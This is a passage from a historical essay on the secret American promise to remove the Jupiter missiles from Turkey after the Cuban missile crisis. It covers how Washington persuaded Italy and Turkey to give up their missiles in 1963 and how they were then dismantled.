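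Bernstein describes a proposal, made late in the meeting, to disable the Jupiters, inform Moscow, and then attack Cuba, in the hope that the Soviet Union would leave Turkey alone. He relies on a draft message to the NATO governments and on the memory of Donald Wilson, a government information official. Bundy and Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, both denied knowing of such a plan. But after the meeting Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States shouldn't trade the missiles in Turkey if it was ready to give up their use, a question that makes little sense without such a proposal. Ball agreed and suggested assigning Polaris submarines to the area instead.

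Kennedy then took a few advisers into the Oval Office. In later accounts collected by the National Security Archive, the participants agree that Rusk proposed the solution. The president's letter to Khrushchev would not mention Turkey. Robert Kennedy would tell Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that there could be no bargain over the Turkish missiles, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. Sorensen later explained that this would give Khrushchev something to tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership.

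According to Bundy, everyone present feared the consequences of a public bargain made under pressure and at Turkey's apparent expense. They also knew some of their colleagues might see even a private assurance as a betrayal, so they agreed to tell nobody outside the room. The discussion must have been brief, because Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 and met him at the Justice Department half an hour later.

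At 8:05 the State Department cabled the president's letter to Moscow. In it Kennedy accepted the terms of Khrushchev's private letter. The nearest he came to mentioning Turkey was an offer to consider "with our allies any useful proposals" for easing tension between NATO and the Soviet bloc.

The minutes of the ExComm's third meeting, which began at nine, do not record anyone reporting the promise. President Kennedy read out a message from Norstad, who recommended rejecting the trade. Robert Kennedy, who had made the promise to Dobrynin that evening, suggested waiting another day before deciding on the Soviet offer. The president agreed that Finletter should not raise the withdrawal of the Jupiters at NATO, nor Hare with the Turks. McCone, who took notes, was among those who heard the advisers from the Oval Office discuss a matter they had already settled as if it were still open.

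The instructions to Finletter went out by telegram at 12:12 a.m. on Sunday. He was to tell the council that the United States was pressing for a solution "in Cuban framework alone", and the telegram called it "of the utmost importance" that he give no hint of readiness to accept the exchange. Bundy, who knew about the promise, was one of the telegram's two drafters. Washington was therefore misleading the alliance within five hours of the talk with Dobrynin, through an ambassador who did not know he was doing it.

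### What Robert Kennedy promised

There are two early records of the talk. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that night in a telegram published as *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). The American version, Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), is dated 30 October. Both men wrote that they first discussed the lost U-2 and the danger of war, that Kennedy asked for an answer by the next day, and that Dobrynin was the one to bring up Turkey.

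| | Dobrynin's cable, 27 October | Robert Kennedy's memorandum, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the missiles | The president saw no insurmountable difficulty and was ready to agree | No quid pro quo, and no deal of any kind |
| NATO | A public announcement would "seriously tear apart NATO" | The decision was up to NATO, which could not make it under Soviet threat |
| Time | Four to five months, as the minimum | Four or five months, in a sentence that someone crossed out by hand |
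| Secrecy | Extremely confidential; besides the Kennedy brothers, two or three people in Washington knew | No mention |
| The Turkish government's consent | No mention | No mention |

Dobrynin's version is more credible on the main point. He wrote within hours, before he could know how the crisis would end, although an ambassador may well have wanted a concession to sound firm. Kennedy wrote three days later to Rusk, who had proposed the message and hardly needed a report on it, so his memorandum looks more like a paper for the files. The crossed-out sentence supports this reading. In it, Kennedy said he had mentioned the four or five months on Rusk's instructions and had told Dobrynin he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in that time. Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that the diary behind it was "very explicit" that the missiles were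 part of the deal, and that he had cut this out.

For years Bundy and Rusk maintained that Robert Kennedy had only told Dobrynin what the president already meant to do. Rusk recalled that he telephoned Kennedy to stress this, but that Kennedy was already with Dobrynin and had delivered the message. The distinction let officials deny a deal with a fairly clear conscience. But the president would remove the Jupiters only after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its own missiles, and only if it kept quiet. An assurance with those conditions is hard to tell from a bargain, so the distinction made little difference to Khrushchev. Bundy also remembered that Kennedy was told to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. Neither early record contains that warning, though Dobrynin plainly understood the need for secrecy.

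Robert Kennedy cited NATO's procedures to explain the delay. Neither record shows him suggesting to Dobrynin that those procedures might end in a refusal or that Turkey might have to agree. Khrushchev's public proposal had at least required Turkey's permission for the inspectors.

### The letter that Robert Kennedy gave back

Khrushchev wanted the promise in writing. On 28 October, the day he publicly agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he wrote President Kennedy a private letter about the missiles in Turkey. Dobrynin brought the unsigned letter to Robert Kennedy's office on the evening of the 29th. Robert Kennedy read it twice, made no comment and kept it overnight. After talking to Rusk and to Llewellyn Thompson, the administration's adviser on Soviet affairs, he called Dobrynin back the next afternoon and asked him to take the letter back.

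The letter explicitly tied the settlement in Cuba to the bases in Turkey. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that this link had alarmed the Kennedy brothers most. Robert Kennedy told him that the president confirmed the understanding and would carry it out on the schedule already indicated, but would not put it in even the most confidential letter. Robert Kennedy said such a letter might surface somewhere and could do irreparable harm to his own political career. He offered his word instead, and reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to Khrushchev to withdraw American troops from Thailand.

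The Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) gives Kennedy's account of the same fifteen minutes. In it, he called the letter misleading and repeated that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin said he understood that there was none. But Kennedy also recorded telling Dobrynin that the United States expected to work out a satisfactory solution with its NATO allies within four or five months. When Dobrynin said that Moscow had no intention of publishing the correspondence, Kennedy replied that Moscow had also said it never intended to put missiles in Cuba.

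The two accounts contradict each other on whether an understanding existed. Dobrynin's account explains why Robert Kennedy's memorandum doesn't describe the promise, since Kennedy had just refused to leave a written trace of it. If Khrushchev had simply misunderstood, the president could have written back to correct him. Returning Khrushchev's letter let the president avoid confirming or denying the promise on paper.

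Dobrynin took the letter without waiting for instructions, reasoning that a refusal would only weaken the assurances he had just heard. Khrushchev was left with no American document he could produce if Kennedy did not keep his promise. Robert Kennedy had first said the government would need at least four to five months, but he now treated that as the period in which it would act.

### Rusk's reserve plan

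On the evening of 27 October, nobody in the Oval Office knew whether Khrushchev would accept a concession he could not mention in public. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared for a refusal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, Rusk explained that the president was worried about what would happen if the Soviets insisted on including the Jupiters explicitly.

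According to Rusk's letter, which the State Department's volume quotes, Kennedy told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement for U Thant to make. It proposed removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give it to Thant only after a further signal. Kennedy could then have accepted a proposal that appeared to come from the United Nations. Bundy, who read the letter to a conference of former officials and scholars, added that the plan deliberately bypassed Stevenson's mission in New York. Khrushchev accepted the private terms on Sunday morning, and Rusk never sent the signal.

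The evidence for the plan is weak. Rusk wrote about it a quarter-century later, and by his own account the only others who had known of it were Kennedy and Cordier, both dead by then. He gave his instructions by telephone, and his records of his calls during the crisis have not survived. No one has produced the statement. Rusk also wrote that the Jupiters "were coming out in any event", which repeats the administration's earlier claim and is hard to reconcile with the fact that no one had ordered their removal before the crisis.

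Still, the plan fits what Kennedy repeatedly said on the tapes that day, that he could not go to war over missiles of so little value. He quite likely had Rusk prepare it. The arrangement left the decision to use it for later, and Bernstein, writing before Rusk's disclosure, could not tell from the documents whether Kennedy would have made a public trade or invaded Cuba. A public trade would have done more damage in Ankara, though the Turks would at least have learned of it when everyone else did. Nothing in Rusk's account suggests that anyone meant to consult them first.

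### The nine who knew

According to Bundy, whose list the National Security Archive accepts, the Americans who knew of the promise besides the president and Robert Kennedy were Rusk, McNamara, Bundy himself, Ball, Sorensen, Thompson and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense. Sorensen spoke of six people in the room at the meeting, while Rusk named only five. On 30 October, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only he, the president, Rusk and Thompson knew.

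Johnson was not in the circle, although he had attended the ExComm that day and had both argued for a trade and warned of its dangers. The Joint Chiefs were outside it too. Taylor, their chairman, later learned that Kennedy had decided to withdraw the Jupiters, which did not tell him that Kennedy had promised Khrushchev he would. In the following months, Rusk and McNamara told Congress that there had been no deal. The Turkish and Italian governments, the North Atlantic Council, and the American ambassadors who dealt with them knew nothing of it.

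The secrecy confused the government's own staff. Some officials in the State Department's European bureau were convinced that Kennedy had approved a trade. Their colleague Seymour Weiss believed that their superiors had rejected one, and he was puzzled enough to ask for an "accurate reading". John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, took charge of removing the missiles without learning the reason. McNamara recalled telling him not to ask, because "I'm not going to tell you".

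### Why the Italian missiles went too

The promise covered only the fifteen missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy's and Khrushchev's memoirs both extend it to Italy, but these are later recollections, and neither Dobrynin's cable nor Kennedy's memorandum mentions the Italian missiles. The National Security Archive (2023) concludes that Kennedy and Dobrynin did not discuss them.

Removing only the Turkish missiles would have looked like a trade. The administration planned to tell its allies that the Jupiter was obsolete and Polaris was better, but it could hardly tell Turkey this while leaving thirty Jupiters in southern Italy. If every Jupiter went, officials could present the withdrawal as a modernisation of NATO's forces. Kennedy and McNamara had been willing to give up the Italian missiles since the first week of the crisis, so including them was a small concession.

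During the ExComm's discussions, McNamara had proposed to "get Italy to go along with us", because that would put more pressure on Turkey. Hare had made a similar suggestion from Ankara. Reinhardt reported that Rome was open to a replacement, so Washington had reason to expect that the Italians would agree first and leave the Turks with weaker grounds for refusing.

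## How Italy and Turkey were brought to agree, November 1962 to March 1963

Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that removing the missiles from Turkey would take four or five months, which meant the end of March 1963 at the latest. The administration now had to get Italy and Turkey to give up missiles they owned and hosted, without letting them find out why. In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti use American and Italian records, most of them previously unpublished, to reconstruct how it did this.

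Some early resistance came from inside the State Department. On 9 November William Tyler, the assistant secretary for European affairs, and Seymour Weiss gave Rusk a memorandum against removing the missiles, or at least in favour of waiting until a "later time". Neither man knew about the promise. Tyler argued that without general agreement in the alliance, including the consent of Italy and Turkey, the United States could not phase out the missiles unless it was ready to be accused of abrogating "specific or implied agreements". The phrase does not make clear whether any written clause required the hosts' consent or whether they would merely feel that one did. Burr and Nuti point out that Rusk, who did know about the promise, could accept a "later time" because the promise also allowed for a delay.

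### The case for "modernization"

McNamara and Rusk first raised the subject at a NATO meeting in Paris in mid-December. McNamara met Giulio Andreotti, the Italian defence minister, on the 13th and İlhami Sancar, the Turkish defence minister, on the 14th. Rusk talked separately to Turkey's foreign minister, Feridun Erkin.

The Americans argued, according to the State Department's *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey* (1962), that NATO ought to modernise its missiles. The Jupiters were ageing and exposed, and would have been an inviting target if the United States had attacked Cuba. A new crisis, perhaps over Berlin, would let the Soviet Union threaten Italy and Turkey again. The Americans therefore proposed to dismantle the Jupiters by 1 April and replace them with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean. Italy and Turkey could help SACEUR choose the submarines'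 targets.

Most of this was true, which made it a good cover story. But according to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), McNamara also told Sancar that the United States had firmly refused to discuss the matter when the Russians compared their missiles in Cuba with the Jupiters in Turkey, and that this was still its position. McNamara was one of the nine Americans who knew this was false. He also asked Sancar to tell as few people as possible, because the Soviets should under no circumstances learn what they were discussing, although the Soviet leadership had already known for seven weeks.

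The April deadline was harder to explain than the removal itself. McNamara told Sancar that Berlin might reach a crisis in about three months. A month later the Italians heard that Kennedy had to show Congress by 1 April that he had cut wasteful spending. The talk with Dobrynin explains the date better than either reason, since five months from that evening ended on 27 March. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Italian leaders in Rome in January and told the American embassy that "almost everyone" he had spoken to believed there was a Soviet-American agreement. Several of them cited the April deadline as a clue.

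On 27 December Kennedy asked McNamara what was being done to remove the missiles, and McNamara then pressed Rusk for a firm date. On 5 January Kennedy approved the State Department's plan for approaching the two governments. Around the same time, the Joint Chiefs sent senior commanders an urgent message saying that the government was giving "serious consideration" to a withdrawal. They told the commanders to start planning on the assumption that Italy and Turkey had already agreed. The National Security Archive describes the message as misrepresenting the president's decision.

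### Italy

Andreotti had taken the proposal calmly in Paris. He wanted the Americans to raise it officially so that Italy would not have to, and any removal to happen before the parliamentary elections due that spring. By 9 January he had changed his mind about the timing. Reinhardt (1963), in *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1327 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC*, reported that Andreotti first asked whether the April date was important, because the government would find removal much easier after the elections. The left, which had revived its campaign against the missiles, would claim a great victory, and the right would condemn a great defeat. Reinhardt replied that Washington wanted the missiles replaced as soon as possible, preferably well before 1 April. Andreotti seemed to accept this.

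His other objection was about Italy's standing. Some two thousand Italians operated, maintained and guarded the Jupiters at Gioia del Colle. Closing the brigade would be a "graphic step backward", ending Italy's part in the nuclear defence of the West. Andreotti thought the best replacement would be a two-key share in the Polaris submarines, though he realised this was not practical soon. His second choice was to put Polaris missiles on the *Garibaldi*, the cruiser with the empty launch tubes.

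Reinhardt would agree only to study the cruiser as part of the multilateral force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries that Washington hoped to create. His offer for the Southern European Task Force, an American unit in northern Italy, was more definite. The United States would replace the unit's old short-range nuclear missiles, called Corporals, with newer Sergeants. Andreotti said this would help, but Reinhardt thought he cared at least as much about the Americans staying. In Paris McNamara had told Andreotti that Washington wanted Italy to take over the task force and that the Sergeants depended on the removal of the Jupiters. He had also said that American support would continue for an interim period, and this assurance was part of what Italy got for giving up the Jupiters.

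At this meeting Andreotti took several telegrams from a file and showed them to the ambassador. They came from the Italian embassy in Ankara and relayed what Turkish officials had said about the American proposal to remove the missiles from Turkey. The Italian ambassador in Ankara had not known that the proposal also covered Italy. He reported that the Turks did not object in principle but would want another form of two-key nuclear participation in return, preferably in submarines. Both host governments were therefore asking Washington for a dual-key replacement, and each knew roughly what the other wanted. An unsigned Italian paper of the period suggested a joint Italian, Turkish and American arrangement for the submarines, but the published documents show no sign that the two governments ever proposed this to Washington together.

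President Antonio Segni was harder to persuade than Andreotti. In a telegram published by the National Security Archive, Reinhardt described a private talk with Segni on 13 January. Segni understood the need to replace obsolete weapons but was not persuaded that the Jupiters made the West more vulnerable, since he thought any war in NATO Europe would be nuclear anyway. He had been defence minister when Italy made the politically difficult decision to accept the missiles, which had since become a symbol of its unusual contribution to NATO. Kissinger found him resentful that Washington had decided to remove them during the Cuban crisis and then waited three months to tell his government.

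Prime Minister Fanfani made the final decision for Italy. He met Kennedy at the White House on 16 January and described the day in his diary (*Diary Entry of Amintore Fanfani for 16 January 1963*, 1963). When Fanfani asked for the conditions, Kennedy listed a date of 1 April, American Polaris submarines in place of the Jupiters, and Sergeants in place of the Corporals. Fanfani said he wanted to think and to see McNamara first. That afternoon he suggested to McNamara that the Jupiters might be useful for space launches, and that Italy's missile specialists could work with the task force in Verona. McNamara refused to change the date.

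Fanfani also raised the possibility of a deal with Moscow. He wrote that Kennedy and McNamara both denied negotiating with the Soviet Union about withdrawing the bases. They told him that on 28 October they had feared a Soviet attack on the bases, which would have led to American nuclear retaliation. The denial was accurate for Italy in the narrowest sense, since the promise covered only Turkey, but Fanfani was asking whether the withdrawal came out of a bargain, and Kennedy told him it did not.

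Kennedy hinted at this meeting that Polaris missiles might still go on the *Garibaldi*, although his briefing papers opposed it. Fanfani let the subject drop, which puzzled people in Italy. Burr and Nuti think he cared more about his coalition, which depended on the support of the Socialists. The Socialists opposed any nuclear weapons in Italy, so a quiet removal of the Jupiters suited Fanfani better than a new nuclear-armed Italian ship. His interests differed from those of Andreotti and the diplomats, and the offer could be convenient for him even though it lowered Italy's prestige.

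On 26 January Fanfani announced that submarines would replace the missiles and would not operate from Italian bases, as Reuters reported in The Press, *Italy To Lose U.S. Bases* (1963). Three days later Andreotti wrote to McNamara that he was ready for "mutual consultations" on the details. Italy had agreed within three weeks of receiving McNamara's letter.

Italian officials kept trying to save the dual key. The unsigned paper objected that Italy would lose the "particular status" it had gained by taking the missiles, and proposed making the replacement a pilot project for the multilateral force. Italians and Americans would serve in the same submarine crews, and both governments would still have to consent to any use. Washington did not take up the proposal. McNamara had decided to send Italy one battalion of Sergeant missiles, but refused to hand over operational responsibility for the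 task force's nuclear weapons or provide the longer-range Pershing missile.

The *Garibaldi* came up once more when Gilpatric visited Rome in February. His briefing book treated the idea as technically possible, with the Americans keeping custody of the warheads, but there were political objections. Turkey might think Italy was getting an unfair advantage in the replacement of the Jupiters, and West Germany might think Italy was getting preferred status. Gilpatric did not have to refuse, because Fanfani told him on 11 February that Italy had given up the proposal.

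The two governments exchanged formal notes on 22 March. Under the draft that the State Department (1963) had sent to Rome on 28 February, Polaris submarines would replace the Jupiters, with no plan to base them in Italy. SACEUR would decide how the submarines were deployed and operated. Dismantling would begin when the first submarine arrived, around 1 April, and the Italian defence ministry and the American military mission would work out anything else. Italy had held a veto over use of the Jupiters, but the draft gave it no part in a decision to fire the submarines' missiles. The draft also set no period for which the submarines had to stay.

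### Turkey

Turkey took longer, mainly because its foreign minister, Erkin, could not speak for its army. In Paris, Erkin had told Rusk that he saw no difficulty as long as the United States made clear that it was keeping a military presence in Turkey and was committed to its defence. Turkey's representative at NATO was angry, but about the original deployment. At a dinner given by the British foreign secretary, he complained in front of several other delegations that the alliance had pressed Turkey into taking missiles that most of its members had turned down, and that the Jupiters were no good.

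Sancar was harder to persuade. He told McNamara that any replacement must cover the same targets and must not leave a vacuum that would attract an attack. He thought the main problem was Turkey's confidence in its ally, and said nobody should get the impression that "the best of Allies" was leaving Turkey to "aloneness". McNamara answered that he could not believe a more efficient weapon would depress anyone. Sancar then brought up the F-104G, a fighter-bomber able to carry nuclear weapons. The Americans had postponed delivery of Turkey's aircraft to December 1963. McNamara thought speeding this up would be hard, but already in this first conversation he suggested a way to help win Turkey's agreement, which was to announce an earlier delivery date together with the replacement of the Jupiters.

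Hare took the formal proposal to Erkin on 12 January. Judging by Hare's *American Embassy Ankara Telegram 765 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1963), Erkin found the plan reasonable but worried about selling it, because he expected ordinary Turks to raise the familiar objection that submarines were a poor substitute for missiles on their own soil. Hare replied that the government had always tried to keep the Jupiters out of the news. Erkin answered with a smile that "Everyone knew about them but didn't say much", and that now they would begin talking.

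Italian agreement put pressure on Turkey, as the Americans had expected. By 17 January, Hare reported in *American Embassy Ankara Telegram 780 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1963), Erkin was "perturbed" that Turkey seemed to be trailing behind the Italians, and he had a debate in the Turkish Senate coming up. On 23 January the Turkish government announced that it would give up its Jupiters. Nash observes that the Turks had more or less committed themselves, since they had publicly conceded the removal before settling what they would get for it.

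The Turks most wanted a place on the submarines. *Jupiter Negotiations* (Bowling 1963), a memorandum by the State Department's desk officer for Turkey, attributes Erkin's hopes to a "mistaken impression" that Turks would help to man the submarines. Turkish negotiators at one point asked for full Turkish crews. Washington refused, and also rejected mixed crews, which Erkin thought "bilateral control of the new weapon" should imply. Sancar also wanted nuclear weapons for Turkey's F-100s, an older American fighter-bomber, before the Jupiters left, but the locks that Kennedy had ordered were delaying deliveries.

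In late January, with the talks stuck, the Pentagon approved giving Turkey the first available F-104Gs in April, but Washington would tell the Turks in writing that this date would become firm only "upon satisfactory conclusion" of the Jupiter negotiations. The State Department authorised Hare to use the early delivery as a "carrot", but warned him against undue pressure. Burr and Nuti judge that the aircraft gave the Americans less leverage than they had hoped.

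Erkin told Hare on 7 February that the military had the "final word". Two days later, Erkin reported that the government accepted the substitution without conditions. The acceptance was less complete than it sounded, because McNamara had not yet answered a letter from Sancar setting out his requests. Some Turkish officials wanted to withdraw the letter. The prime minister, İsmet İnönü, preferred to leave it in place, on the understanding that it expressed Turkish "needs and desires", not conditions. This was convenient for Turkey, because the foreign ministry could appear willing while the defence ministry appeared unsatisfied. Nash leaves open whether the split between the ministries was real or feigned.

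McNamara's reply to the letter pleased Erkin, who tried to explain to Hare why Sancar had been so hard to satisfy. He said Sancar shared a general uneasiness in Turkey that "things may be happening which affect Turkey" without the Turkish government's knowledge. That was why Sancar wanted Turks physically aboard the submarines. The promise to Khrushchev made this uneasiness well founded, but Hare did not know about the promise.

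#### Parliament and General Wood

Early in March, Erkin told Hare that Turkey would accept the American note on removing the missiles, but that the exchange of notes would come into force only when the Turkish parliament had ratified it. In the State Department's *American Embassy Ankara Telegram 1060 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1963), Hare explained that any text that amounted to an agreement would probably need parliamentary approval, and that after so much publicity the government would feel it had to ask for approval anyway. The new exchange was "in effect terminating" the one that had brought the missiles to Turkey. That earlier exchange had never gone through parliament, and opponents of Adnan Menderes, the prime minister whom the army overthrew in 1960, had attacked his government for this.

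Because Turkey had joined in notifying NATO, Hare proposed that the Americans treat its answer as final and, without waiting, go ahead with preparations "up to point of physical removal". This limit suggests he did not think American crews could start taking down missiles at a Turkish base on the basis of an unratified note.

The Pentagon had meanwhile arranged to send Major General Robert Wood, who ran its military aid programmes, to talk to the Turkish general staff. His instructions are in *Department of State Telegram 808 to the American Embassy Ankara* (1963). For the next fiscal year he could discuss 2,020 army vehicles, 47 tanks, 79 armoured personnel carriers, 180 anti-tank missiles, a destroyer, some smaller ships and 23 aircraft. He was not to disclose dollar figures. A committee reviewing foreign aid was about to report, Congress might cut the budget, and the total for Turkey might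 have to come down to $120 million. The State Department asked Hare how to keep the Turks from stalling over the Jupiters.

Hare answered on 8 March that it would be hard to imagine a worse time for a large reduction. The next day, *FY 1964 MAP Levels as Basis General Wood's Discussions in Turkey* (Talbot, 1963) gave the fullest American assessment of what the Turks could do. Phillips Talbot, the assistant secretary responsible for Turkey, wrote that the Turkish military could stall parliamentary ratification or the technical agreements on how to dismantle the missiles. If Wood arrived with a $120 million programme, the generals would see a sudden and catastrophic decline in American interest, and might delay the removal indefinitely out of "stubbornness and near-despair". İnönü could not be counted on to overrule them, because he depended totally on the military and his control over it was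 uncertain.

Most of any aid programme was spent on maintaining existing forces. Talbot calculated that raising the figure to $150 million would roughly double what was left for modernisation, although he expected even this to disappoint the Turks. The administration agreed after Wood had left, and authorised him to discuss equipment up to the higher level, still without mentioning money.

Talbot was arguing for the extra aid and may have exaggerated the danger to get it. But there is separate evidence that the generals were causing delays. Wood visited Turkey from 10 to 13 March. On 18 March, in *American Embassy Ankara Telegram 1097 to the Secretary of State, Washington, DC* (1963), Hare reported that the Turkish military had postponed its approval of the notes because it expected changes that would meet some of its points. After Wood's visit, it no longer wanted any changes. Bowling, who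 had travelled with Wood, wrote in *General Wood's Visit to Turkey* (1963) that there would be "no stalling". He had found the Turkish chiefs of staff badly shaken by the loss of the missiles.

Hare now thought parliament might soon pass a general law allowing the government to make executive agreements, which would avoid a separate bill on the Jupiters. The two governments exchanged notes on the afternoon of 10 April, five days before dismantling was due to start in Turkey. The text of the notes is still classified, but the American draft for Turkey closely followed the Italian one, except that dismantling would wait for the second submarine, around 15 April. The published documents do not show whether the Turks got anything added or whether parliament ever approved the agreement.

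### What NATO was asked

According to Nash, the North Atlantic Council technically had to approve the removal, because NATO had decided on the deployment. The White House did not want a debate. Briefing papers for a presidential press conference in early February discussed how to meet the obligation to the council without allowing "divisive discussion or action", and recommended the word "endorsement" in place of "approval". By then the council's members had read about the Italian missiles in the newspapers.

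The State Department drafted a memorandum for the United States, Italy and Turkey to present together, as they had done when they announced the deployment. The Italians asked instead for a purely American paper with which they and the Turks would "simply concur". Their request fits Andreotti's wish in December for the initiative to come visibly from Washington. Finletter thought a purely American paper was unworkable, and the Italians gave way. Erkin wanted the text to describe the submarines as "especially assigned" to Italy and Turkey, because Turks felt that Polaris was remote. Finletter passed the request on but did not expect the wording to change.

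The council took up the matter around 22 February and, in Nash's account, concluded that the removal was an accomplished fact and needed no approval. The presentation did more to commit Turkey than to consult the alliance. Once Turkey had put its name to the memorandum, Hare could argue that the political decision was final, as he did two weeks later.

### Whether the removal was unilateral

The United States decided on its own to remove the missiles. On 26 October Reinhardt had strongly recommended consulting Italy before Washington made a final decision even "in our own minds", according to the State Department's *Telegram 936 from Rome, October 26*. Kennedy promised to remove them the following evening without asking either host. When McNamara approached the two governments in December, he called the withdrawal a proposal, but both it and its date were fixed. Only the replacement and the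 compensation were open to discussion. Nash writes that both governments resented being informed rather than consulted.

The United States and each host ended the arrangement in law by exchanging notes, which the Americans took some trouble to get. No American official in these documents claims a right to withdraw the missiles without the host's agreement, and Tyler had warned of the accusation that would follow if they did so. This does not show that the hosts had a legal veto on removal, since governments often seek a signature they do not strictly need. The terms of the original Turkish agreement might settle the point, but they remain secret. One piece of evidence suggests that soldiers on both sides had thought about the end of the arrangement. A note filed with Talbot's memorandum mentions an agreement between a Turkish air force general and an American one about who would get the installations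 at Çiğli when the missiles left. They were apparently to revert to the Americans, but the Turks were now demanding them, and the US Air Force wanted to keep everything.

The missiles stood on host bases and the hosts' airmen were to help dismantle them, but American troops held the warheads. As late as 19 March, the Italian defence ministry had no instructions to cooperate, and the American embassy hoped that an early exchange of notes would resolve this. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, suggested that the United States could secretly take back the warheads and leave the missiles in place with dummy warheads. Reinhardt asked Washington whether Italy might keep the missiles, without their warheads, for space research.

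A host that refused to cooperate could therefore have kept some missiles without warheads. These would have added little to Turkey's defence, but they would have embarrassed Kennedy in front of Khrushchev, because a Jupiter looks much the same with or without its warhead. The Turks did not know about the promise, or how much a delay of a few months would have hurt him. They bargained as if their ally wanted to modernise its forces and was for some reason in a hurry. If they had known that the president was working to a Soviet timetable, they could probably have asked for more.

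The hosts did get something for agreeing:

| What the host wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Italy and Turkey: a dual key or their own sailors on Polaris | Refused; their officers would help choose targets at SACEUR's headquarters |
| Italy: Polaris missiles on the *Garibaldi* | Fanfani dropped the request by 11 February |
| Italy: a continued American presence and newer weapons | One battalion of Sergeants in place of the Corporals |
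| Turkey: earlier F-104Gs | 14 aircraft planned for April 1963 |
| Turkey: a third squadron of F-104Gs | Unclear; Nash reports additional aircraft, but the National Security Archive could not establish what Wood promised |
| Turkey: nuclear weapons for its F-100s before the Jupiters left | No known promise |
| Turkey: more military aid | Planning figure raised from $120 million to $150 million |
| Turkey: a visit by a Polaris submarine to Izmir | Agreed, over the US Navy's objections to the port |

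The United States made modest concessions to win the two countries' agreement. The extra $30 million for Turkey cancelled a cut that Washington had been considering for other reasons, and it was a planning ceiling rather than money handed over. By Nash's account, Turkey's additional F-104Gs delayed Taiwan's by six months. Nash thinks both hosts asked for little compared with what one might have expected. Neither could get a replacement for the Jupiters that it had the power to stop the United States from using.

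It is unclear how close the Turkish military came to refusing outright. The American record of Wood's talks with the general staff is still top secret, the relevant Pentagon files are closed, and much of the State Department's material on the Jupiters has been reclassified since about 2001. Italy's presidential archive did not let Burr and Nuti reproduce the paper on saving the dual key. In the open documents, Turkish officers delay, ask for more, and then agree. Nobody in Washington seems to have written down what the United States would do if the Turkish officers refused.

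## Dismantling the missiles and replacing them with Polaris, April 1963

The US Air Force called the removal of the Jupiters Operation Pot Pie, divided into Pot Pie I for Italy and Pot Pie II for Turkey. Air Force leaders knew nothing of the promise to Khrushchev and worked from instructions from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs. On 19 March 1963, Major General W. O. Senter signed the Air Force's *A Plan for the Withdrawal and Disposition* (1963), which scheduled the Italian missiles to go out of service at 12:01 a.m. on 1 April and the Turkish missiles at the same time on 15 April.

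### What happened to the missiles

The Joint Staff had first looked for another use for the Jupiters. Reynolds (1963), in *Withdrawal of Jupiter Missiles*, considered storing them, turning them into space rockets or destroying them, and found "no identifiable requirement" for them. According to Nash, the Air Force and NASA already had more retired Thors than they could convert into boosters. The staff recommended taking the Jupiters down promptly, sending the warheads home and reclaiming parts such as rocket motors, fuelling trailers and electronics. One Air Force general later called the order to salvage the missiles in the "most economical" way "the goddamnest instructions".

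At each site, crews were to lower the missiles and detach the warheads and re-entry vehicles, the casings that protected the warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere. The schedule did not allow for long spells of wind above 25 knots, which would have stopped the work. Aircraft would take the warheads to the United States in batches of nine from Italy and seven from Turkey. The tail sections, which held the guidance systems, would follow six at a time. The plan called for twenty-seven aircraft loads in all.

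Whatever stayed behind had to be "unidentifiable" as a missile by 25 April in Italy and 30 April in Turkey. The Air Force required its crews only to move the missiles from the launch sites to storage and begin separating the engines and dismantling the internal systems. The American embassy in Rome told the Italians that the 25 days covered removing the warheads, nose cones and guidance systems and laying the missiles flat. Salvaging the hulls and disposing of the other equipment might take another six to eight months, according to a telegram that the National Security Archive describes.

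The Italian and Turkish air forces had a large share of the work. The Turkish air force was to guard the equipment, control air traffic, move material overland to the ports and help take the missiles apart. It would also send two representatives to a joint working group, with authority to make decisions for it. The American planners noted that their timetable for Turkey assumed full Turkish support. Both air forces could list the vehicles and ground equipment they wanted to keep.

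The Air Force destroyed the missile bodies and recovered reusable items, whose value Nash puts at $14 million. By comparison, a single squadron had cost about $100 million. Some equipment in Italy went to San Marco, the country's space research programme, much as Fanfani had suggested in January.

In *La 36ª Aerobrigata Interdizione strategica*, a history of the Italian missile brigade, Mariani (2022) writes that the order arrived suddenly and almost nobody at the bases expected it, since the unit had only recently become operational. Fanfani had announced the withdrawal two months earlier, so they may have been surprised by how fast the order came. Mariani describes airmen destroying what they had studied and worked on "almost with anger and a certain sadism".

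The Italian operation ended on 23 April. On 25 April McNamara sent President Kennedy a handwritten note saying that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" and that the last warhead would leave the country on Saturday, 27 April. Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin on 27 October 1962 that the removal would take four or five months.

### Keeping the cameras away

On 30 March the State Department reminded its embassies in Rome and Ankara to avoid a "fallacious comparison" between the dismantling and the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. Officials were not to help reporters or photographers cover the work at the sites. The Air Force would film the operation for its own records, but nobody could release the pictures without approval from Washington.

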